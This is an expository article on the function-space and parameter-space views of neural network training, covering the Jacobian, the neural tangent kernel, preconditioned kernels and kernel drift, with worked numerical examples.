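# Function-space and parameter-space views of neural network training: how optimiser updates change model outputs

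## Two descriptions of a training step and the Jacobian that links them

A neural network is a function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes an input, such as an image or a piece of text, applies a fixed sequence of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear operations, and returns either a single number or a list of scores, one for each possible label or next word. Most parameters are weights, which multiply, and the rest are biases, which add, though "weights" can loosely mean both. θ denotes the full list of parameters and p its length. A textbook example may have two parameters, while the largest models have trillions. Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, reported 2.8 trillion for the language model that Moonshot AI released in July 2026.

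Each training example pairs an input with a target, the output the network should give. Training adjusts the parameters to bring the outputs close to the targets, and a loss function L measures the mismatch between them as a single number. The usual loss for predicting quantities is the squared loss, half the sum of the squared differences. The usual loss for choosing among labels is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the correct label.

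The gradient of the loss, ∇L, is a list of p slopes, one per parameter. Each slope measures how fast the loss rises when that parameter alone increases by a tiny amount, so the gradient as a whole points in the steepest uphill direction. Gradient descent steps the other way:

θ_new = θ − η ∇L(θ)

The learning rate η is a small positive number that scales the step. An optimiser is a rule for turning gradients into steps, and gradient descent is the simplest one. Others, such as Adam and Muon, rescale or otherwise transform the gradient before updating the weights. Training repeats the step thousands or millions of times, usually with a gradient estimated from a small batch of examples.

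### Parameter space and function space

Optimisers act on a network's weights, but people use the network for its outputs, so a training step has two descriptions. In parameter space, where each point is a setting of all p parameters, the step is a short move from one setting to another. In function space, where each point is an input-output function, the same step is a move from one function to a slightly different one. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, use the term "realisation function" for the map from a parameter setting to the function the network computes.

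A function defined on every possible image is hard to work with, so in practice researchers choose a finite set of inputs, usually the training inputs, run the network on each and stack the results into one long output vector, f. With n inputs and k numbers per output, f has nk entries. Each possible value of f is a point in an nk-dimensional space, which stands in for function space in nearly all the calculations. However, two networks with the same f may give different outputs for an input outside the chosen set.

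The residual r = f − y is the difference between the outputs f and the targets y. For classification with cross-entropy, r is instead the vector of predicted probabilities minus the correct labels. Training succeeds on the chosen examples when r shrinks to zero.

### The first-order rule

Suppose one parameter, θ_j, changes by a tiny amount Δθ_j. The i-th output then changes by about that amount times the slope ∂f_i/∂θ_j. If all the parameters change at once, their separate contributions add up, as long as the changes are small. Arrange the slopes in a matrix J, the Jacobian, with one row for each output and one column for each parameter, and the sums for all the outputs fit in one line:

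Δf ≈ J Δθ

The Jacobian J has a row for each output and a column for each parameter, and each entry is the rate at which that output changes with that parameter. Multiplying J by a small parameter update gives approximately the resulting change in the outputs. This is a first-order Taylor expansion, the many-variable form of "change equals slope times distance".

The rule is approximate because it omits the terms in which parameter changes multiply one another. *Dynamical coarse-graining of neural-network training* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a test network with two weights, a and w, whose output is their product, aw. The slope with respect to a is w and the slope with respect to w is a, so J = (w, a). If both weights start at 1 and rise by 0.1, the rule gives an output rise of 0.2, while the true rise is 1.1 × 1.1 − 1 = 0.21. If they rise by 0.01, the rule gives 0.02 and the true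 rise is 0.0201, so a step ten times smaller makes the error a hundred times smaller.

J also depends on the current weights, so the rule holds for one short step at a time. Honarvar (2026), in *Mode Dynamics*, tested it over many steps in small networks that learned to fit y = sin x. The method splits the recorded weight updates into perpendicular directions, uses the Jacobian at that point in training to convert each into an output change, and adds up the results over training. Ten directions, out of 193 available in the mid-sized networks, were enough to reproduce the fitted curve after 20,000 passes through the data, with an average R² of 0.998 over 15 runs, where 1 would be a perfect match. Accuracy fell at later stages. When Honarvar kept the Jacobian fixed at its starting value instead, the reconstruction got steadily worse as training went on.

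### An example with two parameters

The Jacobian does more than translate. It enlarges some weight changes and shrinks others, and two parameters with two training examples are enough to show this. Take a linear model, which multiplies the two entries of its input by θ₁ and θ₂ and adds the products. For such a model J is just the table of training inputs, one input per row, and Δf = J Δθ holds exactly for steps of any size. Let the inputs be (1.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1.1), so that

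J = [[1.1, 0.9], [0.9, 1.1]]

If both weights start at zero, both outputs are zero. With targets of −3 and −1, the residual is r = (3, 1), and the loss, half the squared length of r, is (9 + 1)/2 = 5.

Moving the weights a distance of 1 along (1, 1)/√2 raises each weight by 0.707. Each output then rises by (1.1 + 0.9) × 0.707 = 1.414, so the output vector moves a distance of 2. Moving the weights the same distance from the same starting point along (1, −1)/√2 raises θ₁ by 0.707 and lowers θ₂ by 0.707. One output then rises by 0.2 × 0.707 = 0.141 and the other falls by the same amount, so the output vector moves a distance of 0.2. The two moves are equally long in parameter space, but the first changes the outputs ten times as much because the two inputs are nearly alike. Almost any weight change affects both outputs similarly, and only the small difference between 1.1 and 0.9 allows it to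 affect them differently.

This affects how far the weights must move to remove the error. The residual (3, 1) is the sum of a shared part, (2, 2), and a contrasting part, (1, −1). To cancel the shared part, the weights must move by (−1, −1), a distance of 1.41. To cancel the contrasting part, they must move by (−5, 5), a distance of 7.07. The contrasting part is half as large, but the weights must move five times as far to cancel it. Both moves together take the weights to (−6, 4), where the model fits both targets exactly.

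### Singular values as exchange rates

Any matrix has a decomposition of this kind, the singular value decomposition J = U Σ Vᵀ. The columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors in parameter space, and the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors in function space. The diagonal matrix Σ holds the non-negative singular values σ_i. A step of length 1 along the i-th column of V moves the output vector by σ_i along the i-th column of U. In the example, the singular values are 2 and 0.2, and the directions are the same in both spaces because J is symmetric.

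In *The Geometry of Nonlinear Least Squares*, Transtrum, Machta and Sethna (2010) developed this analysis for scientific models fitted to measurements. They call parameter combinations with a large effect on the outputs stiff and those with a small effect sloppy. They track the eigenvalues of JᵀJ, which are the squares of the singular values of J. In three models, one of them a description of growth-factor signalling in rat cells, the eigenvalues ranged over 15 to 17 orders of magnitude. The exchange rates, which are the singular values, therefore differed by factors of ten million to a billion, compared with a factor of ten in the two-parameter example. The eigenvalues were spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, with no clear gap between stiff and sloppy combinations.

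Neural networks show a similar spread, which Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2025) trace to the data in *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks*. They found that the correlation matrices of images, text and sound recordings all have eigenvalues that cover a very large range. In a linear model, J is the matrix of inputs, so its singular values also cover a very large range. For deep networks, the resemblance between the network's spread and the data's is an empirical finding that theory only partly explains. Because of this spread, the size of a weight change is a poor guide to its effect on the outputs. Honarvar observed this in recorded training runs, where a few directions accounted for most of the change in the outputs and were not necessarily the ones along which the weights had moved most.

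### The tangent space

Small weight movements can produce only output changes of the form J Δθ. These vectors make up the column space of J, also called the tangent space. As the weights vary, the output vector traces out a surface in function space, and the tangent space is the flat sheet that touches this surface at the current point.

In the worked example the tangent space is the whole plane, so some change in the weights can produce any given output change. Suppose instead that both training inputs were (1, 1). Every entry of J would be 1, the two outputs would always change by the same amount, and the tangent space would shrink to the line of vectors (c, c). Training could remove the shared part, (2, 2), of a residual of (3, 1), but no step could remove the remaining (1, −1). In general, any desired output change splits into a part inside the tangent space and a part perpendicular to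 it, and weight changes can produce only the part inside. Transtrum and colleagues compute that part by multiplying the desired change by U Uᵀ, where U keeps only the columns with nonzero singular values.

In the opposite case, parameters outnumber outputs, as they do for any network when the chosen set of inputs is small enough. If the rows of J are then linearly independent, every small output change can be produced by many different parameter changes. The parameter changes that leave the outputs unchanged to first order form the null space of J, which has dimension at least p − nk. Wang and colleagues describe these as weight changes invisible to the chosen outputs.

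### Why distance between weights misleads

Large changes to the weights can also leave the function unchanged. Ramakrishnan (2026) writes in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks* that "parameter space is not function space", and mathematicians have studied this mismatch since the 1990s.

In a network with one hidden layer, each hidden unit multiplies the input by an incoming weight w, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by an outgoing weight a. A common nonlinear function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The network's output is the sum over units, so reordering the units doesn't change it. For example, if one unit has (w, a) = (3, 1) and another has (−2, 5), swapping them moves the weight vector by a distance of about 9.1 but leaves every output the same. A layer with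 ten hidden units has 10!, or about 3.6 million, orderings that all give the same outputs.

ReLU layers also allow continuous changes to the weights that leave the function unchanged. Multiplying a number by 100 before a ReLU has the same effect as multiplying by 100 after it, so a unit with incoming weight 1 and outgoing weight 1 computes the same function as a unit with weights 100 and 0.01. Each hidden unit has one such free scaling factor, as *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) sets out for layers of any width. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) catalogues similar freedoms in other architectures. In transformer attention, for example, multiplying the query weights by an invertible matrix leaves the output unchanged if the key weights are multiplied by the corresponding inverse.

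The rescaled unit also shows the reverse mismatch, in which the same small parameter step changes the output by very different amounts. Its two versions compute the same function, and both return 1 for the input 1. Adding 0.1 to the outgoing weight raises that output to 1.1 for the unit with weights (1, 1) and to 11 for the unit with weights (100, 0.01), because their Jacobians differ. Wang and colleagues make the same point with the product network aw. The settings (1, 1) and (2, ½) both give the output 1, but J is (1, 1) at the first and (½, 2) at the second. With a target of 2, gradient descent initially raises the output at a rate of 2 from (1, 1) and 4.25 from (2, ½).

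Some weight changes leave outputs unchanged only on the chosen inputs. As *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) notes, if no training input has a component along some direction, the incoming weights can change freely along that direction without altering any training output. A new input with such a component would reveal the change. For these reasons, in *Measuring and Regularizing Networks in Function Space*, Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018) cautioned against using weight distance as a stand-in for functional distance, which they define through the expected difference between two networks' outputs on the same inputs.

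### The shape of the loss in each space

The main attraction of function space is that the loss is usually convex there. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Any point where a convex loss has zero slope is a global minimum. The squared loss is convex in the network's outputs, a round bowl with its bottom at the targets, and cross-entropy is convex in a classifier's raw scores. In *Error whitening*, Best McKay, Wetton and colleagues (2026) describe commonly used losses as "almost always" convex in the outputs.

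A loss that is convex in the network's outputs is usually not convex in its weights. The two hidden units from before show why. Suppose that weights (3, 1) and (−2, 5) fit the data perfectly, so that the loss is zero. Swapping the two units also gives zero loss. Halfway between these two settings, both units have weights (0.5, 3), and the network returns 0 instead of 10 for the input −1. If the data include such an input, the loss is therefore zero at both ends of a straight line and positive in the middle, which is impossible for a convex function.

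The parameterisation can also create flat spots in the loss. In the product network aw with a target of 2, the output is 0 when both weights are zero. In function space, increasing the output toward 2 would reduce the loss. But J = (w, a) = (0, 0), so the gradient with respect to the weights is zero and gradient descent does not move.

In the function-space view, the loss is the same simple convex function of the outputs for every architecture, and everything particular to the network enters through J. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) attributes the difficulty of training to the nonlinear map from weights to predictions. An optimiser cannot change the outputs freely, because each step must lie in the tangent space, and J changes as the weights move. In the linear two-parameter example, J is constant and the loss is also convex in the weights, with contours ten times as long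 as they are wide. Anything that slows an optimiser down in that example therefore comes only from the unequal rates at which weight changes produce output changes.

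## How a gradient-descent step changes the outputs: the neural tangent kernel

In a gradient-descent step, the transposed Jacobian Jᵀ converts output errors into a weight change, and J converts that weight change into an output change. The rate at which gradient descent removes error along each singular direction is therefore proportional to the square of the singular value. In the two-parameter example, J stretches the shared direction ten times as much as the contrasting direction, so gradient descent removes shared error a hundred times as fast as contrasting error.

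### From the chain rule to the kernel

Let ∇_f L be the list of slopes of the loss with respect to the outputs, one for each entry of f. A small rise in a parameter θ_j changes output i at the rate ∂f_i/∂θ_j, and that output change alters the loss at the rate ∂L/∂f_i. The chain rule multiplies the two rates and adds up the products over all outputs:

∇L(θ) = Jᵀ ∇_f L

Gradient descent multiplies this by −η, so the weight change is Δθ = −η Jᵀ ∇_f L. Putting that into the first-order rule Δf ≈ J Δθ gives

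Δf ≈ −η J Jᵀ ∇_f L

The matrix K = J Jᵀ is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Jacot and colleagues introduced and named. With n inputs and k outputs per input, K has nk rows and nk columns, regardless of how many parameters the model has. It is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. To first order, a step changes the loss by −η times the squared length of Jᵀ ∇_f L, so a short enough step never raises the loss.

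For both usual losses, ∇_f L is the residual r, provided that f holds the classifier's raw scores in the cross-entropy case. The rule then becomes Δf ≈ −η K r. Averaging the loss over the n examples instead of summing it, as is done in many papers, divides the right-hand side by n, which has the same effect as dividing the learning rate by n.

This derivation requires a step short enough for the first-order approximation to hold, but not a wide network or a special architecture. *Picking Winning Tickets Before Training by Preserving Gradient Flow* (2020), for example, uses the formula for a single discrete step, with a kernel that may change from one step to the next. Researchers call K the empirical NTK when they compute it on a finite network. Large width matters only for the stronger claim that K stays the same throughout training.

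### What one entry of the kernel measures

For a model with one output per input, the entry K_ij is the dot product of the gradients of outputs i and j with respect to all the parameters. A step on example j alone changes the weights by −η r_j times the gradient of output j, so to first order it changes output i by −η K_ij r_j. The entry K_ij therefore measures how sensitive the output on example i is to a step on example j.

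In the two-parameter example,

K = [[2.02, 1.98], [1.98, 2.02]]

A step on the first example alone, with a learning rate of 0.25 and a residual of 3, lowers the first output by 0.25 × 2.02 × 3 = 1.515 and the second by 0.25 × 1.98 × 3 = 1.485. The second output changes almost as much because the two inputs are nearly alike, which makes the off-diagonal kernel entries nearly as large as the diagonal ones. The second residual was 1, so the step overshoots and leaves it at −0.485.

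Sutherland (2024) derives the kernel for a simple network in the lecture notes *Neural Tangent Kernels*. The network has N hidden ReLU units, trainable incoming weights, and fixed outgoing weights of +1 or −1, and it divides the sum over units by √N. Because a ReLU unit has slope 1 when active and 0 when inactive, the kernel between inputs x and x′ is their dot product multiplied by the fraction of hidden units active on both. If the incoming weights start as independent standard normal numbers, this fraction converges to (π − φ)/(2π) as N grows, where φ is the angle between the inputs.

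For inputs of length 1, the kernel of an input with itself is therefore 0.5. For two inputs 60 degrees apart, the kernel is 0.5 × 1/3, or about 0.17, so a step taken for one input moves the other's output a third as far as its own. At 90 degrees the kernel is zero and the two examples do not interact. At 120 degrees it is about −0.08, so a step that raises one output slightly lowers the other.

The same dot product can be computed for an input outside the training set. Sutherland writes the change in the prediction at any point x as a sum over the training examples, where each term is the example's residual times its kernel value with x. In *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) write the kernel as a sum with one term per layer. This is possible because the dot product of two gradients is a sum over parameters, and each parameter belongs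 to one layer.

### Why some errors shrink faster than others

For the squared loss the targets are fixed, so the residual changes by the same amount as the outputs. One step of gradient descent turns r into

r_new = (I − η K) r

where I is the identity matrix. This is exact for a linear model and holds to first order for a neural network. Because K is symmetric, it has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, which are the columns of U in the singular value decomposition of J. The eigenvalues λ_i are the squares of the singular values, along with a zero for each direction that J cannot reach. Splitting r into parts along these eigenvectors makes the parts independent of one another. Each step multiplies the i-th part by (1 − η λ_i), and t steps multiply it by (1 − η λ_i)ᵗ.

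The part of the error along the i-th eigenvector shrinks smoothly if η λ_i is between 0 and 1. Between 1 and 2, it still shrinks but changes sign at every step, and above 2 it grows without limit. All the parts share one learning rate, so η must stay below 2/λ_max, where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue. Parts with small eigenvalues would still shrink at a much larger η, but the part with the largest eigenvalue would grow.

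Parts of the error with small eigenvalues λ_i therefore need many steps. When η λ_i is small, (1 − η λ_i)ᵗ is close to e^(−η λ_i t), so the number of steps needed to shrink a part by a given factor is proportional to 1/(η λ_i). With η near its limit, this is proportional to λ_max/λ_i (Geifmann, Barzilai and colleagues, 2023, *Controlling the Inductive Bias of Wide Neural Networks*). For the slowest part, the ratio is λ_max/λ_min, the condition number of K.

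In the two-parameter example, the eigenvalues are 4 for the shared direction and 0.04 for the contrasting direction, so the condition number is 100. One step with η = 0.25 multiplies the shared part of the residual, (2, 2), by 1 − 0.25 × 4 = 0 and the contrasting part, (1, −1), by 1 − 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.99. The residual therefore changes from r = (3, 1) to (0.99, −0.99).

The loss falls from 5 to 0.98, a drop of about 80 per cent. Each later step shrinks the residual by only 1 per cent, so a tenfold reduction takes about 229 more steps.

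Raising the learning rate helps a little. At η = 2/(4 + 0.04), or about 0.495, the two factors are −0.98 and 0.98, and both parts shrink tenfold in about 115 steps. No fixed learning rate shrinks both parts faster. At η = 0.5 the shared part flips between (2, 2) and (−2, −2) indefinitely, and at η = 0.51 its size grows by 4 per cent per step.

The eigenvalues are more widely spread on real data. Jacot and colleagues estimated the largest ones for 512 MNIST images of handwritten digits, using a network with 10,000 units per hidden layer. The top three were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The eigenvector of the largest was almost constant across the images, like the shared direction in the example. At their learning rate of 1, error along that eigenvector falls tenfold in about 50 units of training time, compared with about 2,130 for the second.

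Eigenvalues further down the list can be far smaller. Geifmann and colleagues cite results for fully connected ReLU networks with inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, where the eigenvectors are wave-like patterns and the eigenvalue for a pattern of frequency k falls roughly as k to the power −d. In three dimensions, a pattern with ten times the frequency would take about a thousand times as many steps to learn. Some other activation functions give eigenvalues that decay exponentially, so gradient descent would need an impractical number of steps to learn fine patterns. This preference for coarse patterns is usually called spectral bias. Jacot and colleagues suggested that it could be useful, because directions with low eigenvalues are typically noisier and stopping early avoids fitting them.

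With cross-entropy loss, the raw scores still change by −η K r, but r consists of probabilities, which do not change by the same amount as the scores. Best McKay and colleagues show that the change in r is the change in the scores multiplied by diag(p) − p pᵀ, where p is the vector of predicted probabilities. With two classes at even odds, the nonzero eigenvalue of that matrix is 0.5. At 99 per cent confidence it is about 0.02, so the same change in scores changes the probabilities about 25 times less. Learning on confident examples therefore slows down even when K is perfectly conditioned, and the factors (1 − η λ_i) apply only to the squared loss.

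### The infinite-width theorems

These calculations describe a whole training run only if K stays fixed, but in a neural network K changes as J changes. The NTK became influential because Jacot and colleagues proved in 2018 that this change vanishes in a particular infinite-width limit.

They consider fully connected networks and let the width of each hidden layer (its number of units) go to infinity, one layer after another. In their setup, called the NTK parameterisation, every weight starts as an independent draw from a standard normal distribution, and the network divides each layer's weighted sum by the square root of the previous layer's width. Practitioners more commonly apply this scaling to the random starting weights instead. Both versions can represent the same functions, but their derivatives differ in size, so gradient descent behaves differently at the same learning rate.

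Jacot and colleagues proved that, at initialisation, the kernel of a very wide network converges to a deterministic limit that depends only on the depth, the nonlinear function and the variance of the starting weights. They also proved that the kernel stays at that limit during training for any finite training time. This second result assumes continuous-time training (the limit of very small steps), a smooth nonlinear function and a total training signal that stays bounded, which holds for the squared loss. They further showed that the limiting kernel has only positive eigenvalues when the inputs lie on a sphere, the network has at least one hidden layer and the nonlinear function is not a polynomial. Every part of the residual then shrinks, and training reaches zero loss even though the loss is not convex in the weights.

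The small two-layer network in Sutherland's notes shows why the kernel stops changing. It has N hidden units, and the output responds to each unit's weights with a slope of order 1/√N. If every unit's weights move by about 1/√N, each unit contributes about 1/N to the output change, and the N contributions add up to a change of order 1. The error of the linear approximation depends on the square of each movement, so it is a sum of N terms of order 1/√N × 1/N, which is of order 1/√N. As N grows, the output still changes by order 1 but this error shrinks, so the network behaves more like its linear approximation.

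Sutherland gives the exact bound for a smooth nonlinear function. With inputs of length 1, a smoothness constant of 1 and a total weight movement of 1, the linear approximation differs from the true output by at most 0.05 at N = 100 and 0.005 at N = 10,000. The corresponding bound for ReLU shrinks much more slowly, as N^(−1/6).

Lee and colleagues extended the result to discrete steps and gave a rate of convergence in the width. They assume fully connected networks whose hidden layers all have width n, the squared loss, a limiting kernel whose eigenvalues range from λ_min > 0 to λ_max, and a learning rate below 2/(λ_min + λ_max). With probability as close to 1 as desired, the output on any input of length at most 1 then stays within order 1/√n of the linearised network's output throughout training. The linearised network is the first-order expansion around the starting weights, f_0 + J_0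 (θ − θ_0). The proof first shows that the kernel changes little and that training converges, then uses the change in the kernel to bound the gap between the two networks. The result also holds in the standard parameterisation if the learning rate shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

Their experiments tested the approximation at practical sizes. A ReLU network with five hidden layers of 2,048 units, trained on 256 images from two classes, closely matched the predicted outputs, individual weights and loss throughout training. A convolutional network with 1,024 channels per layer, trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with momentum and small batches, also closely followed its predicted path. For finite networks, the empirical kernel at initialisation predicted training better than the infinite-width kernel did. The approximation error grew with dataset size and fell with network width. Under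 cross-entropy, the error could become much larger late in training, when some raw scores grow without limit.

Jacot and colleagues ran a more direct test on the MNIST digits. They set the target equal to the network's initial function plus half of the second eigenvector. In theory, the outputs then move to the target in a straight line, and the remaining distance shrinks as e^(−λ₂t). Networks of width 100, 1,000 and 10,000 deviated from the line, and the widest deviated least. The narrower networks also converged faster than the theory predicts, and Jacot and colleagues suggest this is because the kernels of these networks grow during training.

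The constant kernel describes training well only under such conditions. *Mean-field Behaviour of Neural Tangent Kernel for Deep Neural Networks* (Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau, 2019) found that with 300 layers, the linearised network stayed at chance accuracy on MNIST, while ordinary training succeeded.

### The prediction for any input

While the kernel is constant, a closed formula gives the network's output at every step of training on every input, including inputs outside the training set. For an input x, let K(x, X) be the row of kernel values between x and each training input, and let f_0 be the network's outputs before training. After t steps on the squared loss,

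f_t(x) = f_0(x) + K(x, X) K⁻¹ [I − (I − η K)ᵗ] (y − f_0(X))

The last factor is the change that the training outputs need. The square bracket is the part of that change that t steps have achieved, eigenvector by eigenvector. The factor K(x, X) K⁻¹ carries it over to the new input. If training continues until the bracket becomes the identity, the prediction is

f_∞(x) = f_0(x) + K(x, X) K⁻¹ (y − f_0(X))

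Under these assumptions, a very wide network trained to the end makes the same predictions as kernel regression with the NTK, apart from a contribution from its random starting function. Kernel regression, a statistical method much older than the NTK, predicts the value at a new point as a weighted sum of the kernel values between that point and the training points. It chooses the weights so that the formula reproduces the training targets exactly.

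In the two-parameter example, the starting outputs are zero and the targets are −3 and −1. The vector K⁻¹ y is (−25.5, 24.5). For the new input (1, 0), the kernel values with the two training inputs are 1.1 and 0.9, so the prediction is 1.1 × (−25.5) + 0.9 × 24.5 = −6. This matches the final weights (−6, 4), because the output for (1, 0) is θ₁. After the first step at η = 0.25, the training loss has fallen by 80 per cent, but the prediction for (1, 0) is only −1.05. After 230 steps it is about −5.5. The prediction converges slowly because most of it depends on the slow contrasting direction.

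Jacot and colleagues compared the formula with networks trained on four points of a circle. They trained ten networks at each width, 50 and 1,000, for 1,000 steps, starting from different random weights. The spread of the resulting functions was close to the infinite-width prediction even at width 50.

### The kernel when an optimiser transforms the gradient

Many optimisers multiply the gradient by a matrix before taking the step. With such a matrix P, called a preconditioner, the weight change is −η P ∇L(θ). The derivation is otherwise the same and gives

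Δf ≈ −η J P Jᵀ ∇_f L

When an optimiser multiplies the gradient by a preconditioning matrix P, the kernel J P Jᵀ replaces the NTK. *Task-Driven Kernel Flows* (2026) starts from this form, with weight decay added, and treats ordinary gradient descent, natural gradient and K-FAC (a layer-by-layer approximation to natural gradient) as choices of P.

If P is symmetric and has only positive eigenvalues, the earlier analysis applies with J P Jᵀ in place of J Jᵀ. Such a P can change how fast each part of the residual shrinks and the directions along which the residual splits into independent parts. It cannot produce output changes outside the tangent space, because J P Jᵀ has the same column space as J.

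A preconditioner can change the kernel almost arbitrarily. *Changing the Kernel During Training Leads to Double Descent in Kernel Regression* (2023) shows that a suitable preconditioner P replaces the NTK with any chosen kernel. The computation scales with the number of parameters times the square of the number of inputs. Geifmann and colleagues avoid the large matrix P by multiplying the residual by an n × n matrix S before it passes through Jᵀ, which turns the kernel into K S. They prove that, for sufficiently wide networks, the residual then follows (I − η K S)ᵗ up to a small error. Choosing S = K⁻¹ would make every part of the residual shrink at the same rate.

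Karakida and Osawa (2020), in *Understanding Approximate Fisher Information for Fast Convergence of Natural Gradient Descent*, call the preconditioned kernel isotropic when it is a constant α times the identity. Each step then multiplies every entry of the residual by 1 − α η, and in the infinite-width limit a learning rate of 1/α removes the whole error in one step. Natural gradient, which uses the inverse of the Fisher information matrix as P, meets this condition. The Fisher matrix measures how much the model's predictions change when its parameters change, and for the squared loss it is Jᵀ J up to a constant. In their experiments, keeping only the diagonal entries of the Fisher matrix did not meet the condition.

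In the table, the superscript + marks the pseudo-inverse, which inverts a matrix on the directions where it is nonzero and returns zero on the rest. It is needed because JᵀJ has no ordinary inverse when there are more parameters than outputs.

| Method | Preconditioner P | Kernel in function space, J P Jᵀ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | I | J Jᵀ, the NTK |
| Natural gradient, squared loss | (Jᵀ J)⁺ | the projection onto the tangent space, which is the identity if the rows of J are linearly independent |
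| Diagonal methods | D, with one positive number per parameter on its diagonal | J D Jᵀ, the NTK with each parameter's contribution rescaled |

Adam and Muon do not fit the table exactly, because their updates are not linear in the gradient. Adam divides each parameter's averaged gradient by a running estimate of its size, and its first step is essentially the sign of the gradient. Muon changes each layer's gradient matrix so that all its singular values are close to 1. In the two-parameter example, the gradient is (3.3, 2.7) for the first training example alone and (0.9, 1.1) for the second. A sign-based optimiser changes both weights by −η whether it uses either example or both, whereas the gradient-descent step for both examples is the sum of their separate steps. A diagonal P can reproduce one recorded step, but that P depends on the residual and gives the wrong update for a different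 residual.

For adaptive optimisers, *Tensor Programs IVb* (Yang and Littwin, 2023) replaces the kernel matrix with a nonlinear operator that maps the loss slopes ∇_f L to the change in the outputs. The operator reduces to the NTK when the optimiser leaves the gradient unchanged. The output change is still proportional to the learning rate, but doubling the residual no longer doubles the output change.

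## When the kernel changes during training

The fixed-kernel formulas assume that each step is short enough for Δf ≈ J Δθ to hold and that K is the same at every step. The linear approximation can have error when steps have finite length, and K can drift over many steps. A smaller learning rate reduces the error within each step but does not stop the drift.

### The error within a step and the drift between steps

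Carrying the Taylor expansion one term further gives the change in the i-th output as

Δf_i = J_i Δθ + ½ Δθᵀ (∇²f_i) Δθ + smaller terms

Here J_i is the i-th row of the Jacobian, and ∇²f_i is the p × p matrix of second derivatives of that output. Each entry of ∇²f_i measures how fast one slope in J_i changes when one parameter changes. For a gradient-descent step, Δθ = −η ∇L, so

Δf_i ≈ −η (K r)_i + (η²/2) ∇Lᵀ (∇²f_i) ∇L

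The kernel term is proportional to η and the correction to η². A linear model's second derivatives with respect to its parameters are zero, so the fixed-kernel formula was exact in the two-parameter example.

The same matrix of second derivatives also changes the kernel. The step changes row i of J by about (∇²f_i) Δθ. Kernel entries are dot products of these rows, so they change by an amount proportional to η.

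The product network aw shows both effects. At a = w = 1, with a target of 2 and η = 0.1, one step raises each weight by 0.1. As we saw for this step in the earlier example, the second-order term adds 5 per cent to the predicted output change. The kernel, a² + w², grows by 21 per cent, from 2 to 2.42.

At η = 0.01 training needs about ten times as many steps, each with a hundredth of the error, so the total error falls about tenfold. Smaller steps don't reduce the kernel's drift, because training still ends at a = w = √2, where the kernel is 4, twice its starting value.

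### The kernel regime and feature learning

In the kernel regime, the rows of J barely change during training. The network then behaves like its linearisation around the starting weights, and it fits the data by reweighting a fixed set of features, which are its gradients at those weights. In feature learning, the gradients change substantially during training. The last layer shows how this relates to internal representations. The derivative of the output with respect to a last-layer weight is the activation of the hidden unit that feeds it, so if training changes which inputs the hidden units respond to, it also changes the kernel.

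Chizat, Oyallon and Bach called the kernel regime "lazy training" in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2019) and traced it to the scale of the model's output. For the product network, let the output be α(aw − 1), which is 0 when both weights are 1, and let the target be 1. Training must then raise aw from 1 to 1 + 1/α. The kernel, α²(a² + w²), grows from 2α² to 2α²(1 + 1/α), a relative increase of 1/α. It doubles when α = 1 and grows by 1 per cent when α = 100. When α is large, tiny weight changes are enough to produce the full output change, and they change the slopes by only a small fraction.

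Similarly, in the infinite-width theorems, the output sums so many small contributions that no single weight has to move far. The result also depends on the parameterisation, because infinitely wide networks still learn features under some other scalings of the weights and learning rates.

The learning rate matters too, because a step that is too long for the current kernel can move the network to weights with a different kernel. If the product network starts at a = 3 and w = 1/3, its output is again 1 but its kernel is 9.1. With very small steps, the output rises to the target of 2 and the kernel ends at 9.7. With η = 0.25, stability requires a kernel below 2/η = 8, so the fixed-kernel formula predicts that the residual will change sign and grow by 28 per cent at every step. The residual does grow in size from 1 to 1.9 over the first two steps, but the large swings also shrink the weight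 a, which lowers the kernel. After ten steps, the output is within 0.01 of the target and the kernel is about 5.7.

*Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jiang, Cohen and Li, 2025) describes how a learning rate large enough to destabilise a wide network at the start of training makes the largest kernel eigenvalue drop until training is stable again. Lewkowycz and colleagues (2020) called this the catapult mechanism. A wide network can therefore leave the kernel regime if the learning rate is high enough.

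### How far the kernel moves in real networks

*Deep learning versus kernel learning* (2020), by Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues, was an early study of kernel drift. It found that the kernel first evolves, then enters a phase in which it changes very little. More recent measurements give conflicting results on whether the kernel settles in this way.

The clearest recent evidence that the kernel changes early in training and then settles comes from a vision transformer, a network that splits an image into patches and relates them through attention. In *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a standard medium-sized one (ViT-B) for 800 epochs, or passes through the data, to reconstruct hidden patches of photographs from a 50-category subset of ImageNet. They computed the kernel on ten fixed training points and measured its distance from the limit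 their theory predicts. The distance fell sharply in the first 50 epochs and then stayed near zero. The ten-by-ten kernel matrix looked almost identical at every checkpoint from epoch 219 to epoch 799.

The kernel settles after 50 epochs, but by then it has moved far from its starting value. A linearisation around the starting weights would therefore describe this run poorly, though one around the weights at epoch 219 might describe the rest of training well.

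In *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024) trained ResNet-20, a convolutional network, on the CIFAR-10 images for 63,000 steps and measured how much the gradients of its raw scores changed over one epoch, averaged over 256 test images. The gradients in every layer became more stable at about the point when two copies of the network, trained onwards with different batch orders, could first have their weights averaged with little loss of accuracy. Constant gradients would explain why this averaging works, because averaging the weights of a linearised model is the same as averaging its predictions. However, some gradients kept changing, so the network never trained fully linearly. Starting from a network already trained on photographs of house numbers made the gradients in the hidden and final layers settle earlier, but those of the normalisation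 parameters changed more.

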